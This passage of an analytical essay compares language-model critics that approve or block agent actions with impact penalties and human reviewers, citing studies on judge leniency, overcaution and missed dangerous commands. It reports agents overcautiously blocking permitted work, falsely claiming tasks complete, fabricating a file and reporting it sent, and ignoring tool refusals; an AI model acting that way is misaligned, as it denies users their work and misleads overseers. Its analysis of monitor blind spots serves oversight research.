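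Varying which screenshots the judges saw changed their accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing the agent's thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. The judges evidently relied far more on the agent's account than on the screen. They also had more trouble catching failures that showed mainly on the screen, such as misreading it, than planning failures, which left traces in the text.

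This result is compatible with Anthropic's, even though removing text helped Anthropic's critic and hurt these judges. A click at some point on a screen means little without an explanation, while much of a typed command's meaning is clear from the command itself. When Sun and colleagues kept the actions and removed only the agent's reasoning, which is closer to what Anthropic does, accuracy fell by just 1.8 points. The agent's account can help a critic on average and still mislead it when the agent is mistaken.

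These are the runs that matter to an approver. The kitchen robot's proposal to "discard spoiled food" is this kind of account. A critic that sees only those words has no other evidence with which to detect the robot's error.

### A lean towards yes

The judges in OSReward also accepted failed runs more often than they rejected successful ones, about three times as often when pooled across models and about twice as often among the strongest judges. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task. On a simple average of the 27 judges' rates, they accepted about 23% of the failures and rejected about 7% of the successes, so the larger number of failures in the collection doesn't explain the difference.

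Sun and colleagues attribute this leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's text, because a failed run often ends with a confident claim of success. The leniency was worse on a harder set of 284 recordings, many of which human annotators had disagreed about. The best judge overall, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 69.7% of these, and one small model caught only 1.5% of the failures. A few models tended to be too strict instead.

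These judges were assessing task completion rather than safety, but the kitchen critic could make a similar error when the robot describes its own proposal as reasonable.

The critic's instructions can add to its bias toward approval. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) studied a small Llama model that judged short answers about videos against reference answers. They varied only the worked examples in the judge's prompt. With one "yes" and three "no" examples, or two of each, the judge accepted about as many answers as human annotators did. With three "yes" examples and one "no", it accepted 86.0% of the answers on one dataset, where the annotators had accepted 56.5%. It wrongly accepted 66 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected seven.

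Skewing the examples towards "no" caused no matching drop. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so extra "yes" examples reinforced that tendency. They tested only one set of four examples with a "yes" majority, and it also had a different mix of questions. A separate comparison using single examples gave a result in the same direction.

This could matter to anyone who builds a critic from past decisions. According to Anthropic, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so examples drawn at random from those decisions would be far more lopsided than the set that misled the Llama judge. A larger critic might be less affected by the skew, but balancing the examples takes almost no effort.

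### When further reasoning clears a correct alarm

Auto mode's fast filter gives its verdict without written reasoning, and the same model then reasons at length about whatever the filter has flagged.

Anthropic measured both versions on ordinary actions, real oversteps and artificial attempts to leak data. The last column below follows from the other two.

| Actions tested | Filter alone | Filter, then reasoning | Share of alarms that reasoning cleared |
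|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked | about 95% |
| 52 real oversteps | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | about 11% |
| 1,000 artificial leaks | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | about 4% |

The reasoning stage does a lot of good. It clears nearly all of the false alarms and only a small share of the true ones. But it never looks at an action that the filter has let through, so it has no chance to correct the filter's misses. It can only add to them:

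total miss rate = m + (1 − m) × c

The share of harmful actions wrongly approved is m + (1 − m)c, where m is the filter's miss rate and c is the share of true alarms that the reasoning stage clears. For the real oversteps, this is 0.066 + 0.934 × 0.11, or about 0.17. Every mistake the reasoning stage makes about a harmful action is a wrong approval. Since c can't be negative, the total can't fall below m, however well the model reasons.

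The size of the increase is uncertain because there were only 52 real oversteps. The filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. But the direction of the change is reliable, because the same actions went through both versions. The leak test shows a change in the same direction on a larger sample, where reasoning let through about 39 attempts that the filter had caught.

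It is less clear that the reasoning itself was the cause. Anthropic gave the second stage time to reason but also removed the instruction to err towards blocking. A model that answered as quickly as the first stage, but under a more relaxed instruction, might have approved some of the same flagged actions.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, compared short and long verdicts more directly. They gave small language models a reference answer and asked them to mark other answers as correct or incorrect, either in about a word or with up to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning. Of the 13 models that could do both, 8 did better with the quick verdict in mathematics. Reasoning helped 8 of the 13 on general tasks, and raised one model's accuracy from 71% to 95% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. Sun and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped weak judges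 by a few points and the strongest ones hardly at all.

So there is little reason to think that longer reasoning generally makes a critic more permissive. Its effect in auto mode depends on where it is used. Anthropic uses it only to review alarms, so it can turn a correct block into a wrong approval but never the reverse. In the kitchen, a quick first check of a proposal to throw away an unlabelled jar might well raise an alarm. A longer review could turn up the sour smell, the bubbles and the instruction to clear the counter, which together make a reasonable case for throwing the jar away.

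### Questions that are too narrow

A critic may also approve a harmful action by correctly answering a question that leaves out the harm. If the kitchen critic has to decide only whether food is unsafe to eat, it could reasonably judge a jar of raw, fermenting flour unsafe and approve throwing it out, without considering whether the owner wants to keep it.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, measured a similar effect in radiology. Each of 64 written cases described a small growth in the lung and a life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung that was building up pressure in the chest. When asked for every significant finding, four models mentioned the life-threatening problem almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the growth, GPT-4o mentioned the life-threatening problem in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%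 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the growth, none of the models mentioned the life-threatening problem in any case.

Shin answers the objection that the models were only following instructions by comparing them to viewers in a well-known experiment, who were told to count basketball passes and missed a person in a gorilla suit. For an approver, it makes little difference whether the critic overlooked a harm or left it out because of its instructions. Either way, an action that is safe in the one respect the critic considered but harmful in another goes ahead.

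The effect was weaker in driving scenes, whose hazards were more conspicuous, and one leading model in Shin's wider set of seven kept reporting dangers regardless. Writing a radiology report also differs from approving an action, though if anything, a critic that returns only "allow" or "block" has less room to mention something nobody asked about.

A longer list of questions would help, but the designer would have to think of each harm in advance, which is a problem impact penalties were meant to solve. Anthropic's critic partly avoids this by also checking whether the user authorised the action, which can cover harms that no rule names. Judging from its misses, however, the critic gets this question wrong most often.

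### Unfamiliar objects and places

A language model's knowledge of ordinary kitchens may not apply to this one. The owner might keep her starter in an old jam jar, or call it by a name only her family knows. A critic will probably make more mistakes the more a setting differs from its training text, but the evidence for this is indirect.

In tests by Laddha and colleagues, the best small judges were right 92–97% of the time in mathematics but only 76–80% of the time on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday situations continue. The drop in accuracy from mathematics to general tasks ranged from less than 10 points to nearly 40, depending on the model. A judge that does well in one field may therefore do badly in another. One possible cause is unfamiliarity, and another is that a judge can check a number against a reference answer more easily than it can check common sense.

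Sometimes the critic knows what an action usually does but not what it will do in a particular project. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files before recompiling a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it may remove only files that the computer can regenerate in one project but the source code and its history in another. A critic that reads only the command can't tell these cases apart, however much it knows about programming. This is one reason to judge an action by its observed effects.

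The starter example involves both problems. A critic that had never come across sourdough would probably approve the robot's proposal, and so might an expert baker who saw only the words "spoiled food".

### Critics that block too much

Most of the examples so far show critics approving harmful actions, but many critics make the opposite error and block safe ones. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 household actions, half of them safe and half unsafe. The actions were ordinary, and their safety depended on the state of the room. For example, wiping a stove burner is fine when it is cold but dangerous when it is hot. GPT-5 mini correctly recognised 97.4% of the unsafe actions but only 84.0% of the safe ones. The table gives error rates for six of the models, treating a verdict of "unsafe" as a block.

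| Model | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.8% | 11.4% |

The first three models lean heavily towards blocking, and the last two towards allowing. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, a critic with GPT-5 mini's rates would make about 1,600 wrong blocks and perhaps one wrong approval. The owner would easily notice that something was wrong.

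GPT-5 mini was also one of the judges in OSReward, where it erred toward leniency instead. It accepted about 20% of the failed runs and rejected about 6% of the successful ones. So a critic's leniency depends at least partly on its task and what it gets to read, not only on the underlying model.

The conditions in CAPSafe made danger easier to detect. Farag and colleagues included a general safety reminder in the prompt and described the rooms completely and accurately, so the model could look up whether a burner was hot or a potato had expired. No agent supplied a justification, and the model didn't have to decide what a user had consented to. The test therefore leaves out several conditions that contribute to wrong approvals elsewhere. It also leaves out cases like the starter, which matters because of what its owner wants and not because of any physical hazard.

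Even under these conditions, the models missed some non-trivial harms. They recognised the most severe hazards well but did somewhat worse on the next level down, which includes switching on a microwave with a sponge inside.

### Why a fluent rationale is weak evidence

Language-model critics can explain their verdicts, which an impact penalty can't do in words. It is natural to treat a good explanation as a sign of a good decision. How much of a sign it is depends on how often the critic would write an equally good explanation for a bad one. In terms of odds:

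odds that the approval is right, given the rationale = odds beforehand × (how often right approvals come with such a rationale ÷ how often wrong ones do)

A convincing rationale is probably weak evidence that an approval is right, because language models are good at writing convincing text, even for wrong approvals. Suppose that 1% of approvals are wrong, and that 98% of right approvals and 95% of wrong ones come with a convincing rationale. These numbers are invented, but the two shares are probably close in practice. The odds that an approval is right start at 99 to 1. A convincing rationale multiplies them by 98/95, or about 1.03, which raises them to about 102 to 1. An overseer who read it could lower their estimate of the chance that the approval is wrong only from 1% to 0.97%.

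A rationale also tends to share the verdict's mistakes. When the critic explains why the starter should go in the bin, it relies on the robot's description, as it did for the verdict, so the explanation is not an independent check on the verdict.

When a critic misreads consent, every sentence of its rationale may be true. The user did ask the agent to clean up the pull request, and that can include tidying the project's history. The error is inferring from those facts that the user permitted a force-push, and readers can easily miss that inference in a smoothly written paragraph. Omissions are even harder to spot. In Shin's cases, a thorough work-up of the growth could look complete to anyone who didn't know about the collapsed lung.

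The rationale may also omit what caused the verdict. The Llama judge that Ahmad and colleagues tested gave no reasons, but any reasons would presumably have been about the answers it was judging, not the three "yes" examples in its prompt. Chance can change a verdict too. When Sun and colleagues ran a judge twice on the same recordings, with some randomness in its word choice, 6–9% of the verdicts changed. In those cases, a critic that explains its verdicts would have given reasons for both.

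A rationale is more useful when it contains claims that someone can check. For example, someone can usually check "The user owns this branch" by looking in the repository. "The jar contains spoiled food" can also be checked, but the owner would have to look in the jar, or at least be asked about it before it is thrown away.

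## When does over-caution go unnoticed?

A critic that blocked 1,600 harmless actions in every 10,000 would soon irritate the owner of the kitchen robot, and a robot that never moved would irritate her even sooner. But over-caution is unusually easy for her to notice. She wanted a clear counter and can see that it isn't clear. She also knows that a safeguard can stop the robot, and as the overseer she can investigate it herself.

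Many people who depend on agents are in a worse position to notice or report over-caution. An overseer will learn of it without asking only if someone expected the result, can tell that it is missing, can trace the gap to the safeguard and has a way to report it. If any of these conditions is missing, a wrong block can go as unnoticed as a wrong approval.

### A dropped step and a report of success

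Suppose the owner asks the robot to clear the counter, wipe it and clean the filter in the extractor fan. The critic blocks the filter job because it means taking a cover off near some wiring. The robot clears and wipes the counter, then reports that the kitchen is done. The owner doesn't notice that the filter wasn't cleaned, because it sits behind the cover and she has no reason to check.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents doing much the same in simulated everyday apps. In one task, the user wanted every recommended song on a Spotify playlist, but a supposed compliance notice told the agent to exclude some. Claude Sonnet 4.5 excluded them and reported the task complete without explaining the exclusions. In another task, after a notice threatened its future eligibility, the model made the additions the user wanted, abandoned the removals and marked the task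 as done.

Zhang and colleagues ran nine models on 477 tasks with such pressures, and a language model judged whether each agent's report materially misled the user. The rate of misleading reports ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of these reports made false claims, often about work that had failed, so only part of this result concerns over-caution.

Agents also leave work undone when nothing prevents them from finishing it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. Each collection was small enough for every model to read at once. A file counted as covered if the agent had received even one distinctive line of it.

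In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent missed at least one file entirely. It admitted the gap in 152 of those runs, claimed a complete review in 409, and didn't mention the gap in 213. The user therefore had no warning in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues built the scenarios to be demanding, so the rates may well be lower for easier work.

Caution didn't cause most of these gaps, but a user would depend on the same kind of report to learn of an overcautious omission, and these reports were unreliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's security safeguards led it to refuse the three code reviews outright, which any user would notice. It made 40 attempts at the two document reviews but never covered every file, and in 34 of those attempts it left the user uninformed or misinformed about the gaps.

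After a run with an admitted gap, users knew that someone had to look again. But these runs missed more of the faults that the researchers had planted, 76.8% against 58.2% for runs with a false claim of completeness. This was partly because admissions were more common in the scenario with the hardest faults.

An undisclosed gap can go unnoticed until somebody needs the missing part. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked for an item-by-item check, and the agent said all ten tasks were complete. In the next message, the developer reported a database error, because a column that the new feature needed didn't exist. By contrast, it could take months for anyone to complain about a dirty extractor filter.

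### A blocked agent finds another way

Now suppose the critic wrongly stops the robot from using the dishwasher. The robot washes the plates by hand in cold water, and the owner finds them greasy. She can see that something is wrong, but she will probably complain that the robot is bad at washing up.

Some safeguards encourage this kind of substitution. *OSGuard* (2026) describes one for agents that operate computers. When the safeguard blocks an action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action, up to a fixed number of tries. A wrong block does almost no harm if the agent finds a good substitute, but if the substitute is poor, the user may see a poor result and no sign that anything was blocked.

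Agents sometimes respond to an obstacle by doing something worse than stopping. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. Another agent told the user about the problem and received a lower score for task completion. The obstacle here was a corrupt file, but an agent could respond to a blocked action in the same way.

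A tool's explicit refusal doesn't always stop an agent either. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested six agents with a search tool that refused when a question was unanswerable. For three of them, the average share of these questions they declined to answer rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2%. The tool's refusals were correct, so ignoring them was a mistake, but a user who receives an answer has little reason to suspect that a tool refused.

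Even when an agent clearly leaves a task undone, it can be hard to tell why. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 sets of four tasks for *AgentBoundary*. The tasks in each set share the same tools and workflow, but one looks risky and is authorised, while another looks routine and is unauthorised. Language models scored the results. The table shows results for two models, with and without changes to their caution.

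| System | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorised tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with GuardAgent | 18.2% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with a trained reasoning editor | 57.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 failed to complete 71.3% of the authorised tasks, but that figure includes both refusals and ordinary failures, which Yang and colleagues stress are difficult to tell apart. Varying the agent's caution while keeping the task the same helps to separate them. The reasoning editor, which rewrites the agent's thinking just before it acts, doubled the number of completed tasks. The uncensored version of Qwen completed more than twice as many as the ordinary one. Caution, rather than inability, therefore probably caused much of the original shortfall.

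GuardAgent is an approver, a separate system that writes code to check the agent's tool calls. Out of 1,000 authorised tasks, GPT-5.5 would leave about 713 undone without it and 818 with it. An overseer who came across one of the 818 couldn't tell from the result whether GuardAgent was responsible. In most cases the task would have gone undone anyway. (GuardAgent clearly lowered completion in two of the four models that Yang and colleagues tried it on.)

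*AgentGuard* (2026), a study of a different safeguard for programming agents, could identify lost work because reviewers compared runs of the same agent with and without the safeguard. An ordinary user runs the task once and can't make that comparison. The reviewers judged that the safeguard caused some harmless work to be lost in 55 of 300 runs. In 29 of those 55, it also prevented something abnormal, and a user who heard about that might well not ask whether any harmless work had been lost too.

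### Stopped overnight

An agent is copying a company's records to a backup server at eleven at night when its approver blocks a harmless command. The agent waits for permission, but everyone has gone home. If someone checks at eight the next morning, they will see that the backup has been stalled for nine hours. If nobody checks, the company may not discover that the backup is missing until a disk fails and someone tries to restore the records.

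Agents don't always say so when they hold back from an action. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 tasks, each altered so that the agent ought to refuse or ask a question, for example because a necessary tool was missing or two records contradicted each other. In 17.8% of the runs, the agent held back from the action but neither refused nor asked a question in its final message. For Kimi K2.5, the figure was 37.6%.

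Stopping was the right decision in all of these tasks, so the 17.8% does not measure over-caution. But it suggests that an agent can stop without telling anyone why, and an agent that stops by mistake might do the same.

An overseer might instead watch for regular progress reports and investigate when they stop. But *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) found that agents often omitted reports they were supposed to give, especially while they still had an action to take. A missing report from such an agent could mean that the agent has stopped working or that it is busy.

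### Help that nobody knew to expect

The owner's father is visiting and can't read the small print on a packet of tablets. He asks the robot to read it aloud. The critic blocks this as medical advice, and the robot tells him that it can't read labels. He believes it, so he puts the packet away and doesn't complain.

People do receive wrong explanations of this kind. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 selected conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found an explicit refusal in 138 of them (31%). The models' reasons for refusing were not always correct. Both models are old, and the selection over-represented refusals, so the percentage is weak evidence about assistants today. But whatever the refusal rate, a user who accepts a false reason won't ask again.

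An impact penalty can lead a robot to withhold help without ever refusing a request. Suppose the robot can tell that its owner's sourdough starter needs feeding, but nobody has asked it to help. Under a strict penalty, it leaves the jar alone because interfering would count as impact. The starter dies, and the owner blames herself for forgetting it.

### Drug approval, where rejections are the silent errors

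The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve medicines. It can make a mistake by approving a harmful drug, or by rejecting or delaying a beneficial one. Its critics have long argued that the public notices harmful approvals but overlooks harmful rejections and delays. This is the reverse of the pattern in the kitchen.

*FDA Interest vs Public Interest*, from the American think tank NCPA, contrasts two cases. In 1976 the FDA approved a swine flu vaccine, and 532 people developed paralysis from Guillain-Barré syndrome; 32 of them died. The agency also delayed misoprostol, a drug for gastric bleeding, by more than three years. Patients who bled during those years had little reason to think of an unapproved drug, and no doctor could have said which of them it would have saved.

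A harmful approval also tends to produce the evidence that exposes it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* calls this type of error self-correcting. Patients take the drug, some fall ill, and doctors report the illnesses. When a drug is rejected, patients don't take it, so there are no recoveries to show that the rejection was wrong.

The complaints that reach the FDA are lopsided as a result. In 1974, Alexander Schmidt, then the agency's commissioner, said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating it for failing to approve a new drug (Williams, 2018, *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*).

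In 1962, Congress required companies to obtain FDA approval for all their claims about a new drug before selling it. According to a 1985 Cato Institute article, critics counted an average of 50 innovative new drugs a year in 1955–60 and only 17 a year in 1965–70. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman compared the benefits that patients lost on effective drugs with the money they saved on ineffective ones. He found that the losses greatly exceeded the savings, and estimated that the law's net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

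Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that the FDA gives far too much weight to the harm it does by acting, compared with the harm it does by failing to act, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) describes people who die for want of an unapproved drug as lying in an "invisible graveyard". It cites Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who use Bayesian analysis to weigh the harm of wrongly approving a drug against the harm of wrongly rejecting one.

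Many people who make this case want lighter regulation in general, and defenders of strict review have answers to it. One is about how to value a drug. Peltzman's method relies on consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay. Reason, a magazine sympathetic to Peltzman, predicted that the FDA's defenders would deny that consumers' choices are a good test of whether a drug works. This objection is serious, because if patients could easily tell which drugs worked, there would be much less need for a regulator. Peltzman answered it only partly, by supplementing his analysis with experts' evaluations.

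Defenders can also reply that strict review prevents harms that are just as hard to see. If a drug slightly raised the risk of heart attack in elderly patients, nobody could tell which heart attacks it had caused, whereas a cluster of Guillain-Barré cases stands out because the syndrome is rare and alarming. Patients given a useless drug would get worse much as they would have anyway. The people whom strict review protects are also hard to identify. Nobody can name the American children who escaped harm from thalidomide, although almost all the children it harmed were born in Europe.

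This reply doesn't settle whether the FDA is too strict, but it undermines the idea that harmful drug approvals are inherently visible. They are visible when the injury is unusual enough to notice, or when somebody collects the records that reveal it. Peltzman likewise made lost drugs visible by collecting figures, although these gave only a total and did not identify the victims.

### The reporting channel decides

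Whether an error is noticed therefore depends on which people and records report it to someone who can act, rather than on whether it was a wrong approval or a wrong block. The FDA hears from injured patients and from Congress, but seldom from people who might have benefited from a drug they never heard of. The kitchen owner notices an uncleared counter but doesn't inspect the bin.

The same inaction can be visible to one person and not to another. In a run from *Trilemma* (2026), an agent working for Alice told her exactly what it had done but sent her colleague Dan no explanation, because any answer would have been false or would have put something private on record.

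Benchmarks can also reveal over-caution, because their designers know in advance which tasks an agent should complete. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) says that researchers can tell when agents pause too much but have no systematic way to tell when they proceed without good grounds. The imbalance is the same as in the kitchen, but here it arose because researchers had built tests only for excessive pausing. Yang et al. and Liu et al. now test for both errors.

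The contrast between impact penalties and language-model critics still holds, but in fewer cases. Paralysis under a penalty is visible when it stops a whole task that somebody is waiting for. A slightly weaker penalty may suppress only a few steps, and a designer who lowers λ until the agent seems useful could fail to notice that those steps are missing. A critic's wrong approval is visible when it harms someone who is watching, as when an agent deletes a database that staff are using.

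So the penalty's errors are easier to notice mainly when an agent does one requested job for a person who will check the whole result. This advantage shrinks when the job is long, runs unattended or serves people who don't know what to expect. In those settings, an overseer hears mainly about blocks that annoy someone enough to complain or switch the safeguard off, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the agent is doing all the harmless work it should.

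## Which of the two failures do human overseers catch?

An overseer who doesn't want to depend on complaints can review each action before it happens. The owner of the kitchen robot, for example, could make it ask her permission before moving anything. She would spend half an hour approving requests to move plates, cups and cutlery, and one request among them would be to throw out spoiled food. She would save the starter only if she was still paying attention by then and wondered which food the robot meant.

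This arrangement makes her both the approver and the overseer. Many users of programming agents work this way, and a large experiment has measured how often they stop a dangerous action.

### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic compared its critic with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where the agent asked for permission to run commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about.

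The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The critic blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that the critic allowed.

| | Critic blocked it | Critic allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column of counts matters most for catching a critic's wrong approvals. The critic allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of them, about 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands that the critic blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the critic's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the critic missed seem to have been harder for people too. Having one of these testers review the commands that the critic allowed would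 have lowered the overall miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Six is a small number, so on a rough calculation the true share could be from 2% to 11%. The testers also judged the commands without knowing that a critic had allowed them. A user who does know might read even less carefully.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The critic's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Still, most of the fall is probably due to people no longer reading the commands after approving dozens of harmless ones.

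### What the testers lacked

Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was testing its own product shortly before giving it to more customers. No independent researchers have repeated the experiment on the same commands. Small design choices can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but some features of the design did favour the critic.

The testers didn't own the code, so a deleted folder wouldn't have hurt them, and they were paid to finish a coding task, which gave them a reason to keep clicking. A developer working on her own project would probably be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than a tired developer.

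The testers also lacked knowledge that a real user has. The critic's most common mistake on real oversteps was misreading what the user had agreed to, which a user knows without having to infer it from a transcript. If an agent proposes to cancel her colleague's job, she may recognise the name, while the critic has only two similar numbers to compare. The testers had no colleagues or history in the project, and the planted commands were dangerous regardless of who had asked for them. The experiment therefore compared people with the critic on the kind of harm that the critic recognises best.

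The human result is more worrying in one respect, because these commands were overtly dangerous and people still approved 86% of them. Those people probably would not have stopped a subtle one, unless it affected something they personally cared about.

The comparison covers only the miss rate. Every planted command was dangerous, so the results don't include how often the testers refused harmless ones.

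### Approvals, plans and flagged sessions

Ordinary users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported earlier. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if 99% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Only the experiment, where the right answer was always to refuse, shows that a high approval rate can go with a high miss rate.

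When Claude Code shows the same users a plan of what it intends to do, they reject it 39% of the time, thirteen times the rate for individual commands. A rejection is evidence that the user has read the plan, though it doesn't usually mean she has caught a danger. She may prefer another approach, or may have just realised that her request was unclear.

It probably matters that plans are fewer than command requests, come before the work begins, and describe aims in ordinary language. They also often contain something to object to, which makes them worth reading. If the kitchen robot listed its intentions once, as "load the dishwasher, throw out the jar by the window, wipe down", the owner would have a good chance of noticing the jar, but she might miss it if the robot asked about 60 objects in turn.

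This suggests that an overseer should spend her attention on a few decisions that she can understand and might want to change. But a plan leaves things out. A user could reasonably approve a plan that includes "Clean up the pull request" without learning that the agent would overwrite the project's history, so somebody or something still has to check the individual commands. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Even if people catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands, this advice is sensible as long as such reviews are rare enough to get the attention that plans get.

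Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

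These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, of which 63 (6.3%) contained serious harm. Suppose auto mode also produced 63 harmful sessions, but its blocks triggered extra flags, bringing its total to 2,600 flagged sessions. Its share would then be 2.4%, although it had prevented no harm. Anthropic published the two shares without the number of flagged sessions in each mode, so this possibility remains open.

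Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. People doing risky work may keep manual approval on, which would make it look worse than it is. People who choose auto mode may leave the agent running on longer tasks with more chances for harm, which would make auto mode look worse. A model did the grading, so it may have missed harmful actions that the critic also missed.

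The field comparison is therefore much weaker evidence than the experiment, but its result is in the same direction, and it involves people working on their own projects, which the experiment didn't. Together they are fairly good evidence that auto mode lets obvious harm through less often than users who approve commands out of habit. Neither shows how auto mode compares with someone who reviews a few commands carefully.

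### Rare dangers are easy to miss

The testers' results fit a pattern familiar to people who study airport screeners. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses in the 2005 work rose from 7% when the target was present half the time to 30% when it was present 1% of the time.

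People miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer. In a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. In that session, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work,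 so the signs of those seven must have been visible.

Besides differing in the number of cancers, one setting was a clinic and the other a laboratory, where the radiologists knew they were taking part in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have worked against the result. Their argument is persuasive, but motivated people can still be tired or hurried.

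When targets are rare, people tend to need more evidence before they report one, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. In Evans and colleagues' study, false alarms fell from 27% to 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the same pattern holds for an agent's requests, someone who has seen hundreds of harmless actions would lean towards approval and so wrongly block few requests.

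A good critic makes this worse for the person who checks its approvals. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, an overseer who checked everything the critic allowed would be looking for three or four harmful actions among more than 9,900, or about 0.03%. The players in the search game missed most of their targets even when targets were much more common than that. Reading a command differs from scanning a picture, so the figures may not carry over, but there is no obvious reason why the same problem wouldn't occur with text.

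People may miss rare targets partly because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in how often people missed rare and common targets. The evidence relies on self-reports during a dull online task, though approving permission requests is often similar.

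If so, telling overseers to be more suspicious won't help much. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an effective human overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own attention and actions, and the right intentions. A user with a "deny" button has the power and, presumably, the intentions. But she may not know what a command does, and a sufficiently uneventful job will wear down anyone's attention. She needs no vigilance, however, to notice a wrong block that leaves the plates on the counter.

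*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several plausible remedies that have failed in the laboratory. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether having two people search helps. Mixing known targets into the stream reduces misses, but mainly for real targets that resemble the known ones.

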